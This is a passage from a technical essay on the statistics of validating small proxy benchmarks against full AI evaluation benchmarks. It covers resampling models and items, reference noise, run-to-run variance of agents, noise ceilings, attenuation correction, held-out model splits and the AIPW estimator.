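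The draws have to be of models. Someone who resampled the 45 pairs among ten models as if they were independent would get an interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.95 around an accuracy of 0.85, when the formula above gives 0.66 to 0.94. (A model that comes up twice in a draw forms a pair with its own copy. That pair has no order and should drop out.)

Items are a sample too, and resampling them along with the models makes a considerable difference. Deutsch, Dror and Roth studied programs that score text summaries, with human judgement as the reference, summarization systems as the models and input documents as the items. They split the systems and documents of three datasets into halves, computed a 95% interval for the correlation on one half, and checked whether the correlation on the other half fell inside it. They repeated this 1,000 times per dataset. A well-calibrated 95% interval should contain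 the other half's correlation about 95% of the time.

| Method | Success rate on the three datasets |
|---|---|
| Resample documents only | 58%, 70%, 68% |
| Resample systems only | 76%, 81%, 80% |
| Formula based on normal scores | 72%, 87%, 85% |
| Resample both | 82%, 98%, 94% |

Resampling only documents did worst, from which Deutsch, Dror and Roth infer that more of the variation comes from the systems. If the same is true of AI benchmarks, a builder who wants a narrower interval should test more models before adding more items. Resampling both systems and documents gave wide intervals. On one dataset with 16 systems, the interval for the tau of ROUGE-2, a long-established metric that counts shared pairs of words, ran from -0.09 to 0.84. ROUGE-2 could therefore have put between 9% and 54% of the pairs of systems in the wrong order.

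How to resample items depends on the kind of proxy. If the proxy consists of new tasks, its items and the reference's items need to be resampled separately, but with the same resampled set of models for both. If the proxy is a subset of the reference, one can resample the subset and the remaining items separately, then compute the reference score from both samples together.

The bootstrap fails badly in the common case where a proxy orders every pair of models correctly. Every resample of the models is then ordered correctly too, so the interval runs from 1 to 1, even with only four models. Counting the possible orders is more informative here, because it shows that a proxy that ranked four models at random would get the order right one time in 24.

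Related models need special care. Several sizes of one model, or several fine-tuned versions of it, share much of their training data, and a proxy that overrates one of them will probably overrate the others. The remedy is to draw whole families with replacement and keep each family's members together. A rule from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. If $K$ models come in families of size $f$ and the proxy's errors have a correlation of $c$ within a family, the models are worth about

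$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(f-1)c}$$

independent ones. Twelve models in four families of three, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about six.

### Comparing two proxies

Suppose one proxy gets 38 of 45 pairs right and another gets 34, on the same ten models. Their separate intervals will overlap heavily, but this doesn't show that the proxies are equally accurate. Both were tested on the same models against the same reference, so an easy set of models raises both scores. The comparison depends on the pairs that only one proxy gets right. If the first proxy alone is right on seven pairs and the second alone on three, it also matters whether the seven all involve one model, since the first proxy's lead would then depend on that model alone.

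The usual solution is to compute the difference between the two proxies within each resample. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) does this for metrics that score image captions. It resamples the images with replacement, computes the difference in tau on each resample, and treats two metrics as different only if the interval for the difference excludes zero. Because it compares many metrics, it also applies Holm's procedure, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. This keeps the probability of any false claim below 5%.

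A *permutation test* instead estimates how large a difference would arise if the two proxies were interchangeable. In the version that Deutsch, Dror and Roth recommend, you put both metrics on a common scale, swap their scores for each summary with probability one half, and recompute the difference. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. To measure how often each test detects a real difference, they compared the metric ROUGE-1 with a damaged version that used only a random share of each summary's words. The permutation test detected the difference most often. When they compared whole systems, the paired bootstrap and Williams' test, a traditional choice in machine translation, almost never detected it. So a finding of "no significant difference" between two proxies is weak evidence that they are equally good, especially with few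 models.

When proxies contain different items, their item scores can't be matched and swapped, but one can still swap their scores for each model. Five models allow only 32 combinations of swaps, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/32, or about 0.03.

Gusev and Zaytsev include comparisons of this kind in their protocol for choosing representative datasets. They run 200 trials, each starting from a random 80% of the available datasets. In each trial, every selection method picks between 2 and 20 datasets, and they record how well the resulting ranking of models matches the full one. They then compare the best method with each of the others, using a paired test on the 200 differences with Holm's correction.

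For time-series classification, the best method beat random selection on Spearman's rho ($p < 10^{-29}$), raising it from about 0.92 to 0.95 when averaged over subset sizes. For recommender systems, one method reduced the average displacement of a model in the ranking ($p < 10^{-19}$), but only by about 0.05 places, and no method beat random selection on rho.

Such tiny p-values overstate the evidence. Any two trials share about 80% of their datasets, so they are far from independent, and running 2,000 trials instead of 200 would shrink the p-values further without adding any datasets or models. The main results also keep the models fixed (35 for time series, nine for recommender systems), so they provide little evidence about a new set of models.

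The protocol's intervals are more useful. In time-series classification, the median method needed five datasets for its average rho to reach 0.90, but 11 for the lower end of its interval to reach 0.90. In recommender systems, the median method needed 15 datasets for its average rho to reach 0.90, and no method's lower end reached 0.90 with 20 datasets or fewer.

### Noise in the reference

So far the reference scores have counted as exact, but each has a standard error of approximately

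$$\text{SE}(r_m) = \sqrt{\frac{r_m(1-r_m)}{N}}.$$

A model that scores 0.6 on 89 items has a standard error of 5.2 points, while one that scores 0.7 on 500 items has a standard error of 2.0 points. If two models are three points apart on an 89-item reference and the proxy disagrees about which is better, the reference may well be wrong.

Whether this is the right standard error depends on what the proxy is meant to reproduce. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the total variance into two parts. *Prediction noise* comes from the model, which may solve an item on one attempt and fail on the next. *Data noise* comes from the choice of items, since another equally good set might have suited the model better or worse. Let $p_i$ be the model's probability of solving item $i$. Then

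$$\underbrace{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\text{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{\text{mean of } p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{prediction}},$$

and the square root of each part divided by $N$ is a standard error. Suppose a model always solves 300 of 500 items, never solves another 100, and solves each of the last 100 half the time. Its average score is 0.70. The data variance is 0.16 and the prediction variance is 0.05, so the standard errors are 1.8 points for data noise, 1.0 for prediction noise and 2.0 for both together.

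A proxy builder who wants to reproduce the model's score *on these items* has to worry only about prediction noise. Repeated runs reduce it, and ten runs would bring it down to 0.3 points in the example. (One could also aim for the exact number that a leaderboard recorded from one run. That number has no error by definition, but part of it is luck that a proxy has no way to predict from separate responses.)

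If the builder cares about the *ability* behind the score, both kinds of noise matter. Repeated runs do little about data noise, so ten runs would reduce the total only from 2.0 points to 1.8. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o with web search 64 times on each of the 53 easiest questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. After 3,392 attempts, the 95% interval for its accuracy still ran from 14.0% to 31.4%. A fixed number of attempts is therefore better spread over more questions. For 400 attempts, they calculate that four tries at each of 100 questions give a standard error 68% lower than 40 tries at each of ten, if differences in difficulty between questions account for five times as much variance as inconsistency between tries.

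Wang argues that most people who use a benchmark care about ability, and criticises Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, because its published intervals cover only prediction noise. The criticism is right if the goal is to compare how well the leading models do command-line work, but those intervals are the relevant ones if a proxy only has to reproduce the Terminal-Bench ranking. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* separates the two targets by splitting each benchmark in half and selecting a small benchmark from one half, so that it can measure agreement with that half and with the unused half.

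The standard errors above apply to single models, while a ranking depends on differences between models. The same items tend to be hard for different models, so some of the data noise cancels when one compares models item by item. Wang measured many pairs and proposes, as a rule of thumb, that the standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as that of one model's score. With one run each, two models near 0.6 on 89 items need to be about ten points apart for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. On 500 items, models near 0.7 need to be about four points apart. Averaging several runs reduces the noise further. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the detectable difference falls from 11 points for an unpaired comparison of single runs to between two and four for a paired comparison of averages.

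### How much agents vary from run to run

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report the largest measurement of prediction noise in agents. They tested three open-weight models, each in two *scaffolds* (the programs that let a model use tools) and at two settings of *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in total.

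The standard deviation across identical runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two models will come out in the wrong order about 32% of the time when they are truly one point apart, 17% when they are two points apart, and 1% when they are five points apart. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs per agent, and a one-point difference takes 36.

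Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory makes a model deterministic, did not help. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests still cause tiny differences, which can grow because an agent's later steps build on its earlier ones. In one example, two runs of the same model on a bug in Django, a web framework, were identical for the first 93 tokens (word fragments). One run then searched a single file and patched the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and fixed the bug.

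*WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark of web development, offers a check on the same effect. Its design included two runs of the same coding model, at temperature 0, that should have had identical results on the first attempt. Instead, 113 of 980 tasks, or 11.5%, passed in one run and failed in the other. A second model flipped on 12.7% of 820 tasks. Two runs are enough for a rough estimate of prediction noise, because if a share $q$ of $N$ items flips, and the flips are independent, the standard deviation of one run is

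$$\sqrt{\frac{q}{2N}}.$$

If items flip independently, a flip rate of 11.5% gives a standard error of 0.8 points on 980 items, 1.1 on 500 and 3.4 on 50. The 0.8 is probably too low, because flips in WatchPoint came in clusters. One project went from 30% to 0% because seven of its tasks flipped together.

Noise of this kind often comes from a limited group of borderline tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one mid-range model five times on 32 test scenarios for coding agents. The model passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and was inconsistent on the other 16. The overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale.

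Scores vary more on smaller benchmarks. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared three models from nearly identical training runs. Their scores differed by 1.5 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and by 2.7 to 5.3 points on benchmarks of 50 to 127 tasks. If noise shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to 3.0 to 4.7 points on the smaller benchmarks, so sampling noise explains most of the pattern.

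The extreme case is a benchmark with one task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored the result on a million flights that the agents never saw. They ran six pairings of an agent and a model 52 times each. The standard deviation across runs of a typical pairing (0.0107 on the accuracy measure) was larger than the gap between the best and worst of the six averages (0.0095). When they compared pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one scored higher between 28% and 44% of the time. Separating the agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. These figures are a reason for caution about references with very few, very long tasks, but they shouldn't be applied to a benchmark of 500 tasks, where averaging over items reduces the noise.

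*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that use tools and images, repeated its full evaluation three times for two models and found standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points. It then had an AI judge score the same recorded attempts three times, which gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points. It concludes that both sources of noise are small and that neither changed the ranking. However, in the repeated judging, the weaker model's best score (41.89%) was higher than the stronger model's worst (41.51%), so comparing only those two scores would have reversed the ranking.

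Few proxy builders can afford ten runs of an expensive reference for every model. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) estimated noise from only eight baseline settings, run three times each, and used those estimates to judge 15 other experiments that it ran once. This assumes that the single-run experiments are as noisy as the baselines, which the study checked by repeating nine further experiments. A proxy builder could likewise repeat the reference for a few models and use their noise estimate for the rest. The estimate would be rough because noise differs between agents. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, the noisiest agent had a standard deviation two and a half times that of the steadiest.

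### The noise ceiling

If repeated runs of the reference give somewhat different results, a proxy should not be expected to agree with it perfectly. The natural comparison is a second run of the reference. A proxy with a pairwise accuracy of 0.80 looks mediocre against a target of 1, but not if a rerun of the reference would also score 0.80.

The size of this ceiling depends on the noise and on how different the models are. The *reliability* of the reference is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between models:

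$$\text{rel}_r = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{models}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{models}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}.$$

If the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the median case on SWE-bench Verified, and the true scores of closely competing models have a standard deviation of 3 points, the reliability is 9/11.25, or 0.80. This is also the expected correlation between two runs of the reference. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the two runs would rank about one pair of models in five differently. With a standard deviation of 15 points between models, the reliability would be 0.99 and the runs would rank fewer than one pair in 20 differently.

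A proxy can agree with a run of the reference more closely than a second run does, because the second run has noise of its own. A noiseless proxy that measured the same ability would have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.80}$, or 0.89, with a single run of the reference, and a pairwise accuracy of about 0.85. Most proxies use fewer items than the reference and are noisier, so the second run is usually the realistic upper limit. A formula that averages hundreds of cheap questions might exceed that limit even if the analysis is correct.

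There are two ways to estimate the ceiling, one for each target. Running the reference again on the same items captures prediction noise, which is the noise that matters for the score on those items. Splitting the items into two halves and correlating the models' scores on them also captures data noise. Half a benchmark is less reliable than a whole one, so the correlation $h$ between the halves must be adjusted to $2h/(1+h)$. For example, a correlation of 0.70 between halves implies a reliability of 0.82 for the whole. The same idea works when the reference is human opinion. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* sets one human rating aside and scores it as if it were a metric, which shows how well one person's rating agrees with the others.

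Some methods take the noise into account pair by pair. *Soft pairwise accuracy*, from *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, replaces right or wrong with a comparison of confidence. For each pair of systems, a permutation test gives a p-value for the reference, $p^r$, and another for the proxy, $p^p$. A value near 0 means that the first system is clearly better, a value near 1 that the second is, and 0.5 that the test can't tell them apart. The measure is the average of

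$$1 - |p^r - p^p|$$

over all pairs. If the reference gives 0.45 and the proxy 0.55, ordinary accuracy records an error, but soft accuracy gives 0.90, because neither benchmark could really separate the two. If the values are 0.01 and 0.99, the credit is only 0.02. One drawback is that a proxy too noisy to separate any systems gets close to full credit on near-ties and half credit on clear differences, so 0.5 no longer marks the level of chance.

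Noise in the reference also matters while a proxy is being built. Song and colleagues fit PACE's formula to many resampled versions of each model's reference score so that it doesn't adapt too closely to one sample of items. This can improve the formula, but it doesn't raise the ceiling on agreement in any later test against a single reference run. Averaging more reference runs does raise that ceiling. In the example of close competitors, four runs per model would halve the noise and raise the reliability from 0.80 to 0.94.

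### Correcting for attenuation

Noise in either benchmark makes the observed correlation weaker than the one between the underlying abilities. Statisticians call this *attenuation*. If the errors in the two benchmarks are independent,

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{rel}_p \times \text{rel}_r},$$

where $\text{rel}_p$ is the reliability of the proxy. Suppose the reference has a reliability of 0.80, the proxy has 0.60, and the observed correlation is 0.62. The square root is 0.69, so the corrected correlation is 0.62/0.69, or 0.90. The two benchmarks seem to measure nearly the same thing, and noise accounts for most of the disagreement.

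The corrected figure is useful for deciding what to do next. If it is high, more items or more runs should improve the proxy. If it is low, the proxy measures something else, and extra items won't help. But anyone who uses the proxy today gets the noisy ranking, whose correlation with the reference is 0.62, so a report that gives only the corrected figure makes the proxy look better than it is.

The correction is also sensitive to errors in the reliability estimates, and reliability is hard to estimate from a dozen models. Underestimating it inflates the corrected correlation, which can make almost any proxy look excellent. If the proxy's reliability were 0.75 instead of 0.60, the corrected correlation would be 0.80, and if it were 0.45, the result would be 1.03, which is impossible for a correlation.

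The reliabilities must describe differences between models, in a group with the same range of ability as the one that produced the observed correlation. Published figures often describe something else. For example, Mustahsan and colleagues report an *intraclass correlation*, which is also a measure of reliability, of 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest level of GAIA and 0.63 for GPT-5. This is the share of the variance in one agent's results that comes from differences between questions, so putting it into the formula would give a meaningless answer. The formula is also meant for Pearson's coefficient and has no simple equivalent for tau or pairwise accuracy.

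Finally, the errors in the two scores have to be independent. When a proxy reuses the responses that produced the reference scores, a lucky answer raises both. This shared noise can inflate the observed correlation, and the correction would then inflate it further.

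## Does the agreement hold for models that were not used to build the proxy?

A proxy built from items chosen because they rank the source models correctly will also rank those models correctly, but this is little evidence about how it will rank other models. With 1,000 candidate items and 15 source models, there will be some items that the better models pass and the worse ones fail purely by chance. If the items were worthless, so that every model passed each one with probability one half, the combined score on the 20 items that correlate best with the reference would still have a correlation of about 0.95 with it on those 15 models, but no correlation on new ones.

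Real items carry some information about model performance, so a real proxy loses only part of its agreement on held-out models. The loss depends on how extensively the builder searched for a good proxy, how many source models they used, and how different the new models are from the source models.

### A perfect match on eight pilot models

In *ChartAct*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,440 questions about interactive charts and asked each one in two settings, with the chart alone on a page and inside a dashboard. To save money on expensive models, they chose 300 questions for each setting, using the full results of eight cheaper pilot models. A search algorithm added questions one at a time, then tried up to 25,000 swaps and kept those that made the subset more like the full set. They mainly wanted each pilot model to have the same accuracy on the subset as on the full set, but they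 also tried to match the gaps between models, the mix of difficulty and the mix of chart types.

They then validated the subsets on the same eight models. The ranking matched exactly in both settings, and with the chart alone, the average error in accuracy was 0.06 percentage points. Accuracy on 300 questions can only change in steps of 0.33 points, so this error is about as small as possible. A random sample of 300 questions would typically be off by about two points. The subset did not reverse Qwen3-VL-Plus and Gemma 4 31B, which scored 31.4% and 31.3% on the full set. But a near-perfect fit was to be expected, because the search could choose 300 questions to match only eight accuracies.

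Huang and colleagues used the subsets to evaluate three other models. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 84.5% over the two settings, while the best pilot model averaged 66.0%. The pilot results contain no information about which of the hardest questions a much stronger model can solve, so for Opus the subset is not much better than a random sample. An error of a point or two wouldn't matter for Opus's 18-point lead, but it could matter for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose 46.0% on the subsets is just below Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro's 47.5% on the full set. Huang and colleagues were right to keep the expensive models out of the selection, but they could also have rebuilt the subsets from the results of seven pilot models and tested them on the eighth.

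Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*. Their benchmark has 240 tasks covering eight dimensions of teamwork, such as handling conflict and taking initiative. A cheaper version has 40 tasks, five per dimension. They selected these by repeatedly adding the task that best reproduced a dimension's full score. To see how well the cheaper version would work for new models, they selected 40 tasks using half of the 24 entries in their ranking, scored the other half on those tasks, and repeated this 40 times.

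| How the 40 tasks were chosen and tested | Tau | Pairs reversed | Mean error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen and tested on all 24 entries | 0.95 | 2.5% | 2.3 |
| Chosen on half, tested on the other half | 0.90 | 5% | 3.4 |
| Chosen at random | 0.88 | 6% | 3.7 |

The drop from 0.95 to 0.90 removes most of the advantage over a random choice of tasks. Wu and colleagues also say that the choice of tasks adds little to the ranking, though it reduces the error in the scores. Even 0.90 may be slightly too high. The 24 entries are 18 models plus reruns of six of them with more reasoning effort, and a random split will separate about half of these pairs. The held-out half therefore usually contains a few models whose other version helped to choose the tasks. Keeping both versions on the same side of the split would have avoided this.

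The loss was larger in *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (Kang and Lee, 2026), which reduced 43 benchmarks for models that read images and text from 386,324 items to 9,377. On the 30 models used to build it, the small suite had a rho of 0.959 with the full one. When Kang and Lee rebuilt it on 15 of those models and tested it on the other 15, rho averaged 0.892 over 20 splits. The last step of the construction tries all 8,568 ways of keeping five of 18 categories, and without that step the held-out rho was 0.956. Some loss was unavoidable because five categories contain less information than 18. But the best five also changed from split to split, which suggests that 15 models were too few to identify the best combination.

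Researchers on search engines met this problem much earlier. To compare search systems, people have to judge which documents are relevant to each of a set of topics, and a small set that ranked the systems correctly would save much of this work. In 2009, John Guiver, Stefano Mizzaro and Stephen Robertson showed that some small sets predict the systems' overall effectiveness much better than others of the same size, and they found some evidence that good sets stay good for other systems. In 2011, Robertson chose topics using one group of systems and tested those topics on another group. He found it hard to establish that the advantage carries over, and doubted that anyone could identify topics that are good for evaluation in general.

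### Four ways to split the models

A held-out test is informative only if the held-out models differ from the source models in the way that future models will. The table lists four common splits, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest for a proxy.

| Split | Held-out models | Use that it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| At random | A random share of the models | Adding more models of a familiar kind to a leaderboard |
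| By family | Every version of one base model, or every agent with one scaffold | Evaluating the first model from a new developer |
| By release date | Everything released after a cut-off | Running a leaderboard as new models arrive |
| By ability | The strongest models | Testing a model that may be better than all earlier ones |

Random splits are an easy test because closely related models end up on both sides of the split. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, avoid this by holding out whole model families. Their method predicts a model's benchmark score from its answers to a few questions. It compares those answers with the stored answers of earlier models, places models with similar answers close together on a map, and fits a linear formula that predicts a model's score from its position. In each of 1,024 rounds, they remove one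 family, such as all versions of Llama, and draw source models from the remaining families. They then draw a few questions, build the map, fit the formula on the source models and predict the score of every model in the removed family.

With 16 questions from MedQA, a medical exam, the formula's average error was 6.6 points, compared with 8.7 for the plain average of the same 16 answers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the formula had no advantage at 16 questions, and at 64 its error was 7.0 points, compared with 3.9 for the plain average. A formula can therefore reduce error on one benchmark and increase it on another, even under the same split.

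Holding out a family does not test whether the proxy works for much stronger models, since the other families usually include models both stronger and weaker than those held out. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that predictions may be less accurate when a new model substantially outperforms every source model, but argue that most people evaluate models below the frontier or only want to check that a change has not made a model worse.

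Developers who check a change compare versions of one model, so a proxy should also be tested on such versions. Ok and colleagues fine-tuned small vision-language models with different learning rates and saved checkpoints during training, producing eight stable sets of eight or 12 closely related variants. They had not used any of these variants to choose items. On the broad panel of models, their selection method had raised rho by 0.019 over a simpler method that picks the items on which models differ most. Among the variants, the average gain was 0.082, although their method was ahead in only six of the eight sets. A test on a broad panel can therefore make two proxies look nearly equal when they differ in how well they compare versions of one model.

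Splitting models by date isn't always a harder test than splitting them at random. When Ok and colleagues chose items within fixed categories using the 15 oldest models, the average rho on the 15 newest was 0.936. Random splits gave 0.925, and the difference is smaller than the standard deviation between those splits (0.018). Release date matters mainly because later models tend to be more capable, and a panel that covers a short period may contain no large jump in capability.

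### Held-out pairs and mixed pairs

A ranking that includes held-out models contains pairs of source models, pairs of held-out models, and mixed pairs with one of each. Pooling them can hide poor accuracy on the held-out pairs. Suppose a builder has ten source models and five held-out ones, which form 45 source pairs, 50 mixed pairs and ten held-out pairs. If the proxy correctly orders all 45 source pairs, 45 of the mixed pairs and six of the held-out pairs, its overall accuracy is 96/105, or 0.91, but its accuracy on held-out pairs is only 0.60, which is little better than guessing.

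Larger panels have the same problem. Ok and colleagues chose five benchmarks from a public leaderboard using its 132 oldest models, then tested whether the same five still worked as newer models were added. Rho stayed at about 0.99 as the panel grew to 203 models, but the panel still included the original 132. Only 12% of pairs in the 203-model panel consist of two new models, while 42% consist of two models used to choose the benchmarks. The result would be stronger evidence if it covered only the 71 new models.

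Agreement on mixed pairs is still worth reporting separately, because people often want to know whether a new model beats the best existing one. A proxy can also get mixed pairs wrong while getting held-out pairs right. If it underrates all new models by ten points, for example, it will rank them correctly among themselves but too low against the old ones.

### When the new models are stronger

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) made the most thorough comparison of splitting models at random with splitting them by ability. They tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. The methods had the source models' scores on every item, but could run each held-out model on only 50 items to estimate its score on the full benchmark. The researchers measured the average absolute error of these estimates.

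In the random split, Zhang and colleagues used 75% of the models as source models and held out the other 25%. In the split by ability, they used the weakest half as source models and held out the strongest 30%. They repeated each experiment 100 times. Several of the methods use *item response theory*, a statistical model from educational testing that gives each model an ability and each item a difficulty.

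| Method | How it works | Error, random split | Error, stronger held-out models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Averages 50 random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample with regression | Fits a formula from the marks on 50 random items to the full score | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Random search with regression | Tries 10,000 random samples and keeps the one whose formula does best in cross-validation | 2.7 | 12.8 |
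| Lasso | Fits a formula that may use at most 50 items | 3.6 | 16.6 |
| Double optimization | Adjusts the choice of items and the formula together | 3.0 | 8.2 |
| Principal components | Fills in missing marks from the main patterns among models | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Anchor points, weighted | Groups similar items and takes a weighted average of one item per group | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Anchor points with regression | Fits a formula to those items instead | 3.6 | 13.4 |
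| P-IRT | Predicts missing marks with item response theory | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| GP-IRT | Combines P-IRT with weighted anchor points | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW | Predicts each mark and corrects for the average error | 3.3 | 4.0 |

With random splits, the best method reduced the error from 4.8 points to 2.7. Careful choice of items contributed little to this, since a regression on one random sample already had an error of 2.9 and trying 10,000 samples reduced it by only another 0.2 points. With stronger held-out models, the same two methods were off by about 13 points, while the plain average of 50 random items was still off by only 4.6. The plain average doesn't use the source models, so it isn't affected by how they differ from the new one.

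The methods that learned a formula for predicting full scores from the source models' marks failed worst, at least partly because such formulas pull scores towards the source models' average. Suppose the source models' true scores have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.07, and that measuring each model on 50 items adds random error with the same standard deviation. Half of the variation in the measured scores is then noise, so the formula that best predicts the source models' true scores moves every measured score halfway back to 0.45. For a model similar to the source models that scores 0.52 on the sample, the formula predicts 0.485, which is a sensible correction. But for a new model that has a true score of 0.80 and also scores 0.80 on the sample, it predicts 0.625, which is 17.5 points too low.

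Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar each held-out model was to the source models. Two accurate models will agree on many items just because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of items on which both models succeed or both fail, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their successes were independent. Models with scores of 0.8 and 0.7 would agree on 62% of items by chance. If they agree on 81%, their similarity is 0.19/0.38, or 0.5. For nearly every method except the plain average, the error grew as a model's average similarity to the source models fell. Looking at similarity before trusting a predicted score is therefore worthwhile, and the marks on the sampled items are enough for a rough estimate of it.

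A larger sample did not make the regressions accurate on stronger models. With 200 items per model, the random search was still off by 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the plain average. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method beats a plain average of twice as many items, even with random splits. Their average errors support this for stronger models, where the plain average of 100 items was off by 3.1 points and the best method on 50 items by 4.0, but not with random splits, where the best method on 50 items (2.7) did better than the plain average of 100 (3.3).

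### An estimator that corrects itself

Only one method beat the plain average in both settings. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from *augmented inverse propensity weighting* (AIPW), a technique that statisticians developed for data with missing values. It works in four steps:

1. Draw $n$ of the benchmark's $N$ items at random and run the new model on them.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the new model's mark on an item from the source models' marks on the same item. The $n$ sampled items are the training data.
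3. Use the regression to predict the new model's mark $\hat{s}_{m,i}$ on every item in the benchmark.
4. Average the predictions over all $N$ items, then add the average error that they made on the sampled items.

If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of sampled items, the estimate is

$$\hat{r}_m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{s}_{m,i} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{C}}\left(s_{m,i}-\hat{s}_{m,i}\right).$$

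Suppose the new model solves 35 of 50 sampled items, or 0.70. The predictions average 0.66 on those 50 items and 0.60 on all 1,000, which suggests the sample was easier than the full benchmark. The estimate is 0.60 + (0.70 - 0.66) = 0.64. Zhang and colleagues write the formula differently, but the two versions are equal.

Suppose the regression is badly wrong and every prediction is 0.20 too low. The two averages become 0.46 and 0.40, and the estimate is 0.40 + (0.70 - 0.46), which is still 0.64 because the error cancels out. If the items are a random sample, the average prediction error on them approaches the average error on the whole benchmark as the sample grows, so the correction removes the regression's bias, whatever its cause. The estimator is therefore *consistent*, meaning that it approaches the true score as $n$ increases, even for a model unlike any source model. A hand-picked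 subset would not have this guarantee, because the errors on the chosen items need not be typical of the rest.

Consistency does not make the estimator precise on a small sample. If the predictions are uninformative, their averages on the sample and on the full benchmark are about equal, and the estimate is close to the plain average. The gain depends on the correlation $\rho_s$ between predicted and actual marks across items. According to Zhang and colleagues, the variance falls by a share of at most

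$$\frac{\rho_s^2}{1+n/N}.$$

With 50 of 1,000 items, a correlation of 0.74 would cut the typical error by about 31%, and a correlation of 0.5 would cut it by about 13%. These figures are close to the observed average reductions of 30.4% with random splits and 12.6% with stronger held-out models. The source models' results predict the successes of a model less well when it is unlike them, so the correlation drops and most of the error reduction is lost.

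The formula also implies a smaller gain when the sample is a larger part of the benchmark. With 200 items per model, the reduction was 12.4% for random splits and 2.3% for stronger models. AIPW is most useful when the benchmark is large and each item is expensive. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 images had a lower average error than the plain average of 100 images, although the plain average was better for the models least like the source models.

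### Why agents' ranks survive when their scores don't

Research on agents has produced a more hopeful result. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, studied eight agent benchmarks with 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Agents add a difficulty that question-and-answer benchmarks lack, because the scaffold can change while the model stays the same. Ndzomga compared several ways of choosing tasks under five kinds of split and measured both rho and $R^2$, where

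$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (r_m-\hat{r}_m)^2}{\sum_m (r_m-\bar{r})^2}.$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means the predictions are perfect. An $R^2$ of 0 means they are only as accurate as predicting the held-out agents' average score $\bar{r}$ for every agent, and a negative value means they are less accurate than that.

| Held-out agents | Rho, best method | Rho, average method | $R^2$, best method | $R^2$, average method |
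|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time, same scaffold | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| One agent at a time, any scaffold | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| A random 20% | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Every agent with one scaffold | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| The next agent by submission date | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.52 |

Rho changes little from row to row, but $R^2$ falls sharply. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, $R^2$ was negative for new scaffolds even though rho stayed above 0.90. Ndzomga attributes this to new scaffolds mostly shifting or stretching the scores without changing their order.

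$R^2$ was lowest for random splits, so new scaffolds can't be the whole explanation. The small number of agents may be part of it. Seven of the eight benchmarks had between 13 and 38 agents, so a random 20% is only about three to eight of them. If those few have similar scores, the denominator of $R^2$ is small, and even modest errors lower $R^2$ a lot. Rho is also very noisy with so few agents.

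Ndzomga recommends keeping only the tasks solved by 30% to 70% of earlier agents and reporting only the ranking. This rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks. Its average rho was 0.93 for new scaffolds and 0.95 for agents in order of submission. It failed on the eighth benchmark, SciCode, where only about four of 65 tasks were in that range.

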